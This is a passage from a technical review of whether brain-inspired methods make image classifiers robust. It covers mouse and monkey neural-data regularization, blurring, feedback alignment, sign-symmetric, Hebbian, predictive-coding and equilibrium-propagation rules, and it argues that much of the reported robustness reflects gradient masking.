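Natural images vary most at low spatial frequencies, so pixel similarity depends mostly on the large patches of light and dark in a photograph. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested whether this explains the effect of neural data, using one network regularized with the mouse data and another trained with Safarani and colleagues' monkey data.

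One test used hybrid images, which combine the coarse content of one photograph with the fine content of another from a different class. As the cut-off between coarse and fine rises, more of the hybrid comes from the first photograph. The reversal frequency is the cut-off at which the network is equally likely to name either photograph's class, so a low value means that coarse content is enough to decide the answer. Another measure was the half-power frequency of the smallest adversarial perturbations, which is the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies.

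| Network | Smallest perturbation, levels | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.34 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet18 with mouse data | 3.09 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG19 | 1.93 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG19 with monkey data | 2.64 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

The perturbation sizes are averages under the $L_\infty$ norm. They are larger than those in the 2019 experiment partly because these attacks had to make the network choose a particular wrong class. They are still well below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. For the mouse network, the smallest successful perturbations had a standard deviation of 1.61 levels, so that limit is about three standard deviations above their mean. The network would classify hardly any images correctly under an attack of that size.

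The mouse network relied much more on coarse content than the ordinary one. Mice have poor eyesight, and a typical neuron in their V1 prefers stripes of 0.04 cycles per degree, compared with 2.43 for a monkey. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues adjusted for how large the photographs appeared to each animal and calculated that these preferences correspond to about 2.7 cycles across an image for mice and 16.3 for monkeys. Matching mouse activity therefore favours features that survive blurring. It also improved robustness more than matching monkey activity did, the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit came from sophisticated vision, although the two networks differed in design and training images.

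If reliance on coarse content is what matters, blurring the input should work without any recordings. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur with a width of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet18. A blur of width $s$ multiplies the contrast of stripes with frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}.$$

At this width, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 84% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 6%. An attacker who relies on the finer stripes must make them about 16 times stronger to have the same effect as without the blur, unless the later layers have learned to amplify what remains.

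The blurred network resisted both corruptions and adversarial perturbations better than ordinary networks, and the attack on it used gradients passed through the blur. The networks that other researchers had made robust by adversarial training or data augmentation also relied more on coarse content. However, too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images, which is consistent with Shah and Raj's finding that strong uniform blur hardly helped. The relation between frequency and robustness was also weaker on ImageNet.

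Resemblance to the brain may be a by-product of robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by monkey V1 neurons than non-robust networks do.

### What the recordings add

No study has shown that training on mouse brain recordings gives a benefit that simple image processing cannot match. Thresholded pixel similarities worked equally well in the only direct comparison, and the preference for coarse image content explains much of the remaining benefit.

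Some of the robustness may also come from the predictive model used to remove noise from the recordings, rather than from the animal. The model is a small, heavily regularized network with its own biases about which images are similar. When Li, Brendel and colleagues used similarities from the raw mouse responses, the trained network did not become as robust to noise as it did with the model's predictions. Safarani and colleagues also found that predicted responses worked better than recorded ones. Both groups attribute this to noise in the recordings, and Safarani and colleagues add that the predictions covered far more images, including those used for classification. One way to test whether the model's biases contribute would be to fit the same model to something other than a brain, such as a bank of blurred filters, and use its output as the target.

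The monkey V1 results are stronger evidence that the benefit comes from biology. Shuffling the data removed the whole benefit, and the shift towards coarse content was much weaker than with mice, though the smallest perturbations that fooled the network still grew by more than a third. Safarani and colleagues also found signs that the effect involves more than frequency. They reconstructed images from the activity of the network's early layer under a limit on total contrast, which forces the reconstruction to concentrate contrast where the layer is most sensitive. The reconstructions emphasized object edges and other eye-catching regions more than the original images did when filtered to the same mix of frequencies. That evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and Attias and colleagues did not try pixel targets in place of monkey data.

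Even this gain is modest compared with those from engineering methods. A score of 118% means an average relative increase of 18% in accuracy on corrupted images, while accuracy on clean images fell by three points. PRIME, the augmentation method described earlier, raised a ResNet50's corruption accuracy by about a third on a harder dataset without any recordings. Larger recordings might do better, since the existing ones cover a few hundred to a few thousand neurons and at most about 24,000 images. To show that the improvement came from the brain data, networks trained on these recordings would have to outperform networks that use blurred inputs or thresholded pixel targets, at equal clean accuracy and under white-box attacks of at least 4/255.

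## Feedback alignment and sign-symmetric learning

Biologically plausible learning rules change how errors reach a network's weights during training, whereas neural regularization adds brain data. Several groups have reported that networks trained with feedback alignment or related rules withstand attacks that defeat ordinary networks, and *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) repeats the claim that such rules are intrinsically robust. But a learning rule acts only during training and leaves behind an ordinary network, so anyone who holds the weights can compute the network's true gradient. The attacks behind the main claims instead used the learning rule's own distorted gradient.

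### How each rule sends the error back

Number the layers from 1 to $L$ and write $h_0 = x$ for the image. Layer $l$ receives the summed input $a_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ and passes on $h_l = \phi(a_l)$. All the rules correct the weights in the same way,

$$\Delta W_l \propto -\,\delta_l\, h_{l-1}^{T},$$

where $\delta_l$ is the error signal at layer $l$. At the last layer, $\delta_L$ is simply the output minus the target for the usual losses. The rules differ in how they calculate the error signal for the layers below:

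| Rule | Error signal $\delta_l$ |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $(W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \phi'(a_l)$ |
| Feedback alignment | $(B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \phi'(a_l)$ |
| Direct feedback alignment | $(B_l\,\delta_L) \odot \phi'(a_l)$ |
| Uniform sign symmetry | $(\mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{T})\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \phi'(a_l)$ |

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element, $\phi'$ is the slope of the response curve, and each $B$ is a fixed random matrix.

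Feedback alignment still passes the error back one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead projected the output error directly to every hidden layer, using a separate random matrix for each. Sign-symmetric rules pass the error back layer by layer but use only the signs of the forward weights, so weights of 0.03 and 3 both become +1 in the backward pass. Two variants multiply the signs by random magnitudes, which stay fixed in one variant and change after every update in the other. Sign symmetry solves only part of the weight transport problem, because each backward connection must still match the sign of the corresponding forward connection.

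### Why learning still works

*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) explains that random feedback gradually becomes useful during training because the forward matrices become roughly proportional to the transposes of the feedback matrices.

Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, derived a law that helps to explain this. Take one hidden neuron in a network of rectified linear units, with incoming weights $u$, outgoing weights $w$ and feedback weights $b$. If training proceeds in very small steps, then

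$$w \cdot b - \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 = \text{constant}.$$

Suppose training lengthens $u$ from 1 to 3. Half its squared length rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so $w \cdot b$ must also rise by 4. The outgoing weights therefore shift in the direction of the feedback weights.

In deep networks, the updates from feedback alignment still agree poorly with the true gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) cites measurements on two residual networks in which the two differed by more than 80 degrees in most layers. This is a cosine below 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Sign feedback stays much closer to the true gradient. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, the cosine between the weights and their signs is about 0.80.

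### The cost in accuracy

*Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) released BioTorch, a software library that implements these rules, and used it to compare them. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. The CIFAR-10 networks used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

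| Rule | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.91% | 7.83% | 30.39% |
| Feedback alignment | 1.70% | 29.23% | 85.25% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 1.61% | 32.02% | 82.45% |
| Uniform sign symmetry | 0.94% | 9.19% | 34.97% |
| Sign symmetry, fixed random magnitudes | 0.97% | 10.02% | 36.50% |
| Sign symmetry, changing random magnitudes | 0.91% | 10.13% | 37.21% |

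Fully random feedback works on handwritten digits but fails on ImageNet, where networks trained with it classify only about one image in six correctly. Nøkland's earlier results were better, but he tested only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, his convolutional network misclassified 22.5% of images with backpropagation and about 27% with either kind of random feedback. Sign-symmetric rules lose far less accuracy, so the rules that copy the most information from the forward weights also perform best.

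These differences complicate comparisons of robustness. A network that classifies 15% of clean images correctly has little accuracy for an attack to remove, so its accuracy may barely fall under attack even if the network is not robust.

### A network that only looks hard to attack

A linear network with two pixels and two hidden units shows how a learning rule can mislead an attacker. Let

$$h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad h_2 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad f = 3h_1 - h_2 = x_1 + 5x_2.$$

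The true gradient of $f$ is (1, 5). Sign-only feedback replaces the output weights 3 and −1 with +1 and −1, and all four first-layer weights with +1. Each pixel then receives +1 from one hidden unit and −1 from the other, so the computed gradient is (0, 0).

Suppose the network labels an image "cat" when $f$ is above 2, and the image is (0.5, 0.4), which gives $f = 2.5$. An attack that follows the sign-only gradient never changes the image. An attacker who multiplies the actual weights together finds that lowering both pixels reduces $f$. Lowering each by 0.1 gives $f = 1.9$, so the network no longer labels the image "cat".

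Random magnitudes can make the misdirection worse. If the feedback weights are +1 and −2 at the output and stay at +1 in the first layer, the computed gradient is (−1, −1). The attack then raises both pixels by 0.1, and $f$ increases to 3.1.

This network could still learn well. Training needs error signals only at the hidden units, where sign feedback gives +1 and −1 instead of the true 3 and −1. Both signals have the right sign, and only the first has the wrong size. The two signals cancel in the final step back to the pixels, but training never takes that step because there are no weights below the first layer to correct.

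That final step matters even more for feedback alignment. An attack that uses the rule to send the error back to the pixels needs one more random matrix, $B_1$, between the first hidden layer and the image. No weight update uses $B_1$, so training doesn't align the first layer's weights with it, however well the later layers align. Even if every other error signal were perfect, the attack would raise or lower each pixel more or less at random. Sign-symmetric rules instead use the signs of $W_1$ for this step, and these resemble $W_1$. Attacks that use a rule's own gradient should therefore fail almost completely on networks trained with random feedback and do somewhat better on sign-symmetric ones.

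### The reported robustness

Akrout was the first to claim that feedback alignment makes networks robust, based on experiments with LeNet. He tested it with FGSM and two attacks that repeat the gradient step ten times, and computed the attack gradients for the feedback-alignment network using its own random feedback weights. On MNIST, that network was 98% accurate under attack, compared with 0.03% for a network trained with backpropagation.

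His results are also evidence against a real gain. Accuracy stayed around 97% even when the limit reached 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this limit allows any change to the image, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. FGSM at this limit also changes every pixel by the full range unless its gradient is exactly zero, which should ruin the image even if the direction is random. Yet the perturbed images did not fool the backpropagation network either. The simplest explanation is that most gradients were zero and the images barely changed, as with the saturated networks described earlier.

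Perturbations computed on the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This transfer attack is the weaker kind of attack, so its greater success is a sign of gradient masking, as it was with thermometer encoding.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attacked ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, PGD and two variants of PGD, at perturbation limits up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 pixel levels. Accuracy hardly fell for feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment. It fell for backpropagation and the sign-symmetric rules, though less for the sign-symmetric versions with random magnitudes than for the one with uniform signs. One would expect this order if robustness depended on how badly each rule distorts the attack. They similarly attribute the robustness to noise in the gradients the rules produce.

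The effect is also suspiciously large, because it would mean that a small network never trained on perturbed images had far surpassed the state of the art. The feedback-alignment network classified about 70% of clean images correctly and lost little of that accuracy under perturbations of 25 levels, whereas the best network on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy at only 8 levels.

Sign-symmetric learning was later used for fine-tuning. In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) took AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation and fine-tuned them on several datasets with either backpropagation or sign symmetry. Under FGSM and five-step PGD attacks, the networks fine-tuned with sign symmetry were up to 71.88 percentage points more accurate than those fine-tuned with backpropagation.

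Berriche and colleagues attribute the advantage to "approximate gradients", which obscure the exact gradient that an attack needs. This describes gradient masking, though they present it as robustness. They acknowledge that white-box attacks suit networks trained with backpropagation and that a fairer comparison would use attacks designed for the other learning rules. An attack that uses the trained network's true gradient would already meet that requirement.

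They also tested image retrieval, in which a network finds pictures similar to a query. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, the retrieval score on ImageNet was about 40% for sign-symmetric networks and 12% for backpropagation. But if pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every query into the same uniform grey. No network could then tell one query from another, so the 40% mainly shows that the attack was weak.

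### Hiding the weights in hardware

One defence does deny the attacker the true gradient, by keeping some of the weights in a physical device. The Optical Processing Unit, made by the company LightOn, sends light through a scattering material and measures its intensity. This computes

$$y = |Ux|^2,$$

where $x$ is a list of zeros and ones and $U$ is a fixed matrix of random complex numbers whose values the user does not know. *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation* (2020) proposed a photonic processor of this kind to make direct feedback alignment cheaper, since the rule needs large random projections of the error. Robustness was a later use.

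In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) placed the device between the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network and its classifier. Because backpropagation cannot pass through the device's unknown matrix $U$, they sent a random projection of the output error to the layer below the device and used ordinary backpropagation from there down. They computed the gradients for their PGD attack either the same way or by replacing $U$ with another random matrix. Under these attacks, the network kept 20 to 40 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary VGG-16.

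An attacker with access to the device can estimate the matrix $U$ by feeding the device many inputs. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues calculated that, for a device with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, recovering $U$ takes 72 minutes with a 32% error and 19 hours with an 8% error. The owner can also change $U$ from time to time and retrain only the classifier.

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) used the device in a new classifier for nine adversarially trained networks and reported higher accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for all of them. They then simulated the device on a computer, where the matrix is known, and accuracy dropped sharply when the attack could use the real matrix. This simulation is the closest thing to a true-gradient test of these rules.

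They also gave the attacker partial knowledge, a mixture of the true matrix and a random one:

$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)R.$$

The defence failed abruptly as $\alpha$ and the share of known columns increased, and crude knowledge of the matrix seemed to be enough to break it. Existing recovery methods did not cause this failure. They find a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs but may differ from the true matrix, and using it in the backward pass only partly reduced the network's accuracy.

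If such a matrix reproduces the device's outputs, an attacker could use it as a working copy and compute gradients through the whole copy, even if its entries differ from the original's. For example, multiplying a row of $U$ by a complex number of magnitude 1 changes the entries but leaves every output unchanged, so the copy's gradient is unchanged too. Hidden weights only make adversarial perturbations harder to find, which can be useful for security but isn't evidence that a learning rule produces robust perception.

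### Attacks that ignore the backward pass

Distorted feedback does not change the gradient that a black-box attacker measures from the network's outputs. In the two-pixel network, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $f$ by 0.01, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises $f$ by 0.05. From these two trials, an attacker can recover the true gradient, (1, 5), without knowing the weights.

Berriche and colleagues expected their sign-symmetric networks to be as vulnerable to such attacks as ordinary ones. They tested this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and gradually makes it more like the original while keeping the wrong answer, and with HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary from the network's answers. Averaging their accuracies over three networks and three datasets gives:

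| Attack | Backpropagation | Uniform signs | Fixed random magnitudes | Changing random magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 27.4% | 22.2% | 28.8% | 27.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 28.1% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% |

Under black-box attacks, the large advantage seen under white-box attacks disappears, and in most cases the sign-symmetric networks do slightly worse. Small differences mean little here. Berriche and colleagues describe tests on 5,000 images per dataset, but nearly all their reported accuracies are multiples of 1/32, as if each came from a single batch of 32 images. They also report 87.5% clean ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-18 trained with backpropagation, well above the 69.6% that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout measured for the same design. The black-box results therefore can't show that the two methods are equally robust, but they show no sign of a 70-point gain.

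Other black-box tests gave similar results. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found no benefit from any of the rules against the Square attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues left out the optical device and trained an ordinary digital network with their mixture of direct feedback alignment and backpropagation, but it was no more robust to attacks that estimate the gradient from outputs. This did not surprise them, because they regard the rule as backpropagation with added noise.

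### Whether the learned function differs

Gradient masking explains most of the reported robustness, but these rules might also lead a network to learn a different function. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, showed that the points where feedback alignment stops changing the weights correspond to extrema of the loss, where the true gradient is also zero. Feedback alignment could still converge to a different extremum than backpropagation, with no guarantee that the resulting network is more robust or less.

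Three results hint that the difference in robustness is real. In one, a test on 500 images, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found that networks trained with feedback alignment or sign symmetry were more resistant than ordinary networks to an attack that changes one to five pixels by any amount. The attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the result.

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues found that their mixed training rule, without the optical device, also protected a network against perturbations made on an ordinary VGG-16. They suggest that a network trained with it learns different features from one trained with backpropagation. But perturbations transfer more easily between similar networks. An ordinary VGG-16 has the same design and learning rule as the network on which the perturbations were made, so they would fool it more easily even if the mixed-rule network were equally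 fragile. Perturbations made on a second mixed-rule network would test this, and the ordinary network might resist them better.

The third hint comes from *ROPUST*, where Cappelli, Launay and colleagues used a simulated device. The new classifier was less accurate under attack when they trained it with backpropagation instead of direct feedback alignment. They take this as evidence that direct feedback alignment produces partly robust features. But the experiment covered only the last few layers of a network that already had adversarial training, and the attacker still had to guess the hidden matrix.

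A difference in the learned function could also reflect poor training. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) compares backpropagation with both kinds of random feedback on residual networks, the type used in most of BioTorch's tests. It argues that reasonable accuracy and positive alignment with the true gradient can hide a failure to train the network properly. If random feedback leaves some layers close to their starting weights, any unusual response to attacks may come from those layers rather than from a better learning rule.

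There is even less evidence about robustness to ordinary changes in the input. Robertson and Koyejo speculate that feedback weights might help a network generalize, but they leave tests of distribution shift to future work. In their experiments on digits with 20% of the training labels wrong, networks still generalized after fitting the errors, but so did networks trained with ordinary gradient descent.

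None of these studies reports an AutoAttack test using the true gradient on an ordinary digital network, though one would be easy to run. A researcher could copy the trained weights into a standard network of the same design, which would give identical outputs but compute the true gradient, and then attack that network. Sign-symmetric networks are the best candidates because their clean accuracy is close enough to backpropagation's for a fair comparison. The black-box results give little reason to expect the test to show a large gain in robustness.

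## Hebbian, predictive-coding and other local learning rules

Feedback alignment still sends errors back through separate connections, whereas local learning rules use only signals available at each connection. Some of these rules compute something very different from the gradient of the classification error, so they could lead a network to learn quite different features than backpropagation would. Others approximate backpropagation so closely that there is no reason to expect the rule itself to make a network more robust.

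### Hebbian learning with competition

A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. On its own, this makes weights grow without limit, and nothing stops all the hidden units from learning the same pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, made the units compete. If $x$ is the image, $w_j$ the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ and $I_j = w_j \cdot x$ its total input, the update is

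$$\Delta w_j = \eta\, g_j \left(R^2 x - I_j w_j\right).$$

The factor $g_j$ depends on how the unit's input ranks in its layer. In the scheme that *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) describes, the unit with the largest input gets full Hebbian reinforcement ($g_j = 1$), the next few get a weaker change in the opposite direction ($g_j = -\Delta$), and the rest don't change. The second term in the bracket keeps the length of the weight vector near $R$.

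For a two-pixel image (1, 0), with $R = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.4$, unit A with weights (0.8, 0.6) wins over unit B with weights (0.6, 0.8). A's weights move closer to the image, to about (0.84, 0.55), while B's move further away, to about (0.57, 0.82). Over many images, the units come to specialize in different patterns.

The rule never uses the labels, so something else must train the output layer, and experimenters often use backpropagation for that. Nor is the competition entirely local. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, point out that it typically relies on inhibition across the whole layer. They use a different Hebbian rule for the hidden layers:

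$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, z_j\Big(x_i - \sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Big),$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$. The bracket is the part of pixel $i$ that the hidden units together don't yet reproduce. If one unit already accounts for a pen stroke, the others have little left to learn from it. After each update, Inoue and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

Their output layer combines a Hebbian term with weight perturbation, a trial-and-error method that makes small random changes to the output weights and keeps each change in proportion to how much it reduced the error. The method needs no backward pass, but it learns slowly.

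### Predictive coding: activity first, weights second

In a predictive-coding network, the activity $h_k$ of each layer may differ from the value $f_k(h_{k-1})$ that the layer below predicts for it. The network has an energy, the sum of these squared errors:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left\|h_k - f_k(h_{k-1})\right\|^2.$$

When only the image is fixed, the energy can fall to zero. Every layer then equals its prediction, and the network gives the same output as an ordinary feedforward network with the same weights. During training, the output is also fixed at the correct answer. The hidden activities first shift until the energy is as low as possible. Each weight then changes in proportion to the remaining error at one end of its connection and the activity at the other.

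Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this principle prospective configuration because the network first finds the activity it should have after learning. They illustrate it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of hearing the water but still expect to smell the salmon.

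Suppose the sight drives one hidden unit, which drives both expectations, and the input and all three weights equal 1. The bear expects each sensation at strength 1, and the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. One backpropagation update with a step size of 0.1 lowers both the sound weight and the shared weight, which connects the sight to the hidden unit, to 0.9. The expected sound falls to 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.9.

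In the predictive-coding network, the hidden activity first settles at the value of $h$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\left[(h-1)^2 + (0-h)^2 + (1-h)^2\right],$$

which is 2/3. The smell output now receives a prediction of 2/3 when the target is 1. This positive error strengthens the smell weight and offsets most of the damage from weakening the shared one. With a step size of 0.3, which changes the expected sound by a similar amount, the sound falls to 0.78 and the smell only to 0.96.

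Song and colleagues measure such side effects with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the target direction. In this example, it is 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.98 for predictive coding. They found that alignment drops under backpropagation as networks get deeper but stays much higher under prospective configuration.

### Equilibrium propagation and the limit where backpropagation returns

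Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, introduced a rule for energy-based networks, whose units influence one another until their activity settles. The network settles twice for each training image. In the free state, only the image is fixed. In the nudged state, a weak force of strength $\beta$ also pulls the outputs towards the correct answer. In a Hopfield network, the standard example, the weight between units $i$ and $j$ changes by

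$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{\beta}\left(s_i^{\beta}s_j^{\beta} - s_i^{0}s_j^{0}\right),$$

where $s^0$ is a unit's activity in the free state and $s^\beta$ its activity in the nudged state. If two units have activities of 0.50 and 0.40 when free, and 0.52 and 0.45 when nudged with $\beta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is (0.234 − 0.200)/0.1 = 0.34, and the connection grows stronger.

The network's own connections carry the effect of the nudge backwards, so it needs no separate backward pathway (Kendall, 2026, *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*). But this works only because each connection has the same strength in both directions, a symmetry neuroscientists doubt the brain has. Predictive-coding networks usually need this symmetry too. Song and colleagues note that both directions receive the same update, so weights that start symmetric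 stay symmetric, and that gradual weight decay could also make unequal weights symmetric.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the equilibrium propagation update becomes the exact gradient of the output error, which is what backpropagation computes. The same holds for predictive coding if a weak nudge replaces the fixed output. In the bear's network, a weak nudge hardly moves the hidden unit, so almost no error appears at the smell output and its weight stays the same, just as under backpropagation. Song and colleagues note that a very brief teaching signal has the same effect as a very weak one. The microcircuit model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* has an adjustable nudging strength, so it can learn much like backpropagation when the nudging is weak or from target activities when it is strong.

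With weak nudging, then, equilibrium propagation changes a network's weights in nearly the same way as backpropagation, so networks of the same design should end up about equally robust under either method. Accuracy results in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* support the first part of this claim. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a five-layer predictive-coding network with both methods on four datasets, and the top-1 error rates differed by at most half a percentage point. If a study finds that equilibrium propagation makes a network much more robust, the first explanation to check should be some other difference between the networks.

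### Energy-based networks under attack

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) report such a finding in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* for energy-based networks with four convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Unlike predictive-coding networks, these still pass signals in both directions while classifying an image. They compared these networks with a feedforward network with four convolutional layers, adversarially trained versions of it, and a small vision transformer.

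The attacks were PGD with 20 steps, AutoAttack, the black-box Square attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over all four attacks at every strength tested.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, backpropagation | 43% | 33% |
| Vision transformer | 51% | 31% |
| Energy-based, equilibrium propagation | 58% | 44% |
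| Feedforward, adversarial training ($L_2$ = 0.5) | 60% | 45% |
| Feedforward, adversarial training ($L_2$ = 1.0) | 61% | 46% |

Averaged across attacks, the energy-based network was nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks, without losing clean accuracy. It also did better than every other network on all the common corruptions except changes of contrast. But the averages include weak attacks, on which networks differ little, and the adversarially trained networks did better against PGD and AutoAttack. Mansingh and colleagues also tried several versions of the update and kept the one that performed best under attack, which may exaggerate the network's robustness.

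A network that settles into a stable state could easily mask its gradient, because a small change to the image may have no lasting effect on the activity. Mansingh and colleagues checked for this by running AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, and it did about as well as PGD. They also let the network settle for longer before computing the gradient. This made PGD more successful, levelling off at about 70 steps, whereas a vanishing gradient should have made it less successful. These are sensible checks, though nobody designed an attack specifically for this network.

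The harder problem is that the compared networks differ in architecture. The energy-based network has feedback connections that the others lack, and the feedforward network has batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer. Either difference could affect robustness, and Mansingh and colleagues themselves expected the benefit to come from the feedback. The comparison lacks a control in which the same energy-based network is trained with backpropagation through all its settling steps. Equilibrium propagation approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute there, so the two trained networks should be about equally robust.

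Settling into a stable state is not enough to make a network robust. Deep equilibrium models also settle, but Mansingh and colleagues note that they have not been robust without adversarial training or other defences. The symmetric connections between layers or the training might matter, but distinguishing between their effects would require the missing control.

### Hebbian features under attack

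Hebbian rules don't approximate backpropagation, so using one could plausibly change a network's robustness. Inoue and colleagues compared their rule with Krotov and Hopfield's and with backpropagation, mainly in networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. In the attack tests, all three kinds of network were constrained to nonnegative weights. The attacks on MNIST digits, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, were FGSM and 40-step PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit.

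The accuracy of the network trained with backpropagation fell sharply under both FGSM and PGD. The accuracy of Krotov and Hopfield's network declined gradually under FGSM but sharply under PGD, which means that much of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of FGSM, a one-step attack. With Inoue and colleagues' rule, accuracy stayed stable under PGD up to a perturbation limit of 0.1 and then declined steadily.

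The share of zero weights can't explain why the backpropagation network was less robust than Inoue and colleagues' network, because about 90% of the weights were zero in both. Sparsity can, in principle, reduce the effect of an $L_\infty$ attack. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift a weighted sum by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 100 pixels, each weight is 0.1 and the total is 10. If it is spread evenly over only 10 pixels, each weight is 0.32 and the total is 3.2, so the same attack has less than a third of the effect.

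Nonnegative weights can't be the whole explanation either, since all three networks had them. But the constraint may have put backpropagation at a disadvantage. It lowered the backpropagation network's clean accuracy from 98.3% to 94.5%, and to 11.4%, about chance, when the network had ten hidden layers. Inoue and colleagues don't report attacks on unconstrained networks, so their result doesn't show that the rule beats ordinary backpropagation.

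The remaining difference is in the features. Backpropagation strengthened connections at the borders of the digits, where the classes differ most, while the Hebbian rule favoured the central strokes that many versions of a digit share. Features based on these shared strokes could well be harder to disturb. But Inoue and colleagues report no black-box attack or other check for gradient masking, and their networks rescale the activity in each layer, which could affect the gradient. They also say their defence is weaker than dendritic saturation, which Brendel and Bethge had questioned.

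The test was also easy. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each one to black or white would remove most changes of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the rule reached only 46.1% clean accuracy without the constraint, compared with 55.3% for backpropagation. Adding the constraint lowered the rule's accuracy to 34.0%.

### Learning from few examples and changing tasks

Local rules may do better at forms of generalization other than resistance to attack. With one labelled example per digit, Inoue and colleagues' network classified 45% to 55% of test digits correctly. Backpropagation classified fewer correctly, and Krotov and Hopfield's network only 10% to 20%. The comparison again used nonnegative weights, so it has the same weakness as the attack tests.

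Song and colleagues' comparisons have much better controls. A predictive-coding network computes the same function as a feedforward network with the same weights, so architecture cannot explain a difference. They also searched for the best learning rate separately for each rule. Prospective configuration outperformed backpropagation in these settings:

- **Online learning.** The network updates its weights after every image. Backpropagation relies more on averaging over a batch, because its individual updates are more erratic.
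- **Continual learning.** The network alternates between two tasks, each with five kinds of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. It forgot less of one task while training on the other.
- **Changing tasks.** The experimenters regularly shuffled which output stood for which class. This produced a particularly large advantage.
- **Few training examples, and reinforcement learning** on three classic control tasks.

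It also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Not all biologically plausible rules have these advantages. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum, 2023) found that when a five-layer network was trained online, feedback alignment began to learn effectively only after about 2,000 examples, much later than backpropagation.

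There is some evidence that people learn in the way Song and colleagues propose. They modelled an earlier experiment in which people moved a stick against a force whose direction depended on whether the background was blue or red. When the "blue" force later appeared with a red background, people also changed how they moved on the next blue trial, as if the force had made them think of the blue context. Unlike a network trained with backpropagation, a small network trained with prospective configuration reproduced this, because the feedback activated its hidden unit for "blue" before the weights changed.

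All these benefits concern learning with feedback. When the meaning of the outputs changed, the network received the new correct answers and learned them quickly. Song and colleagues did not test whether a trained network copes with altered images without feedback. The robustness measures in the first section capture that ability, which is different from learning quickly with little interference.

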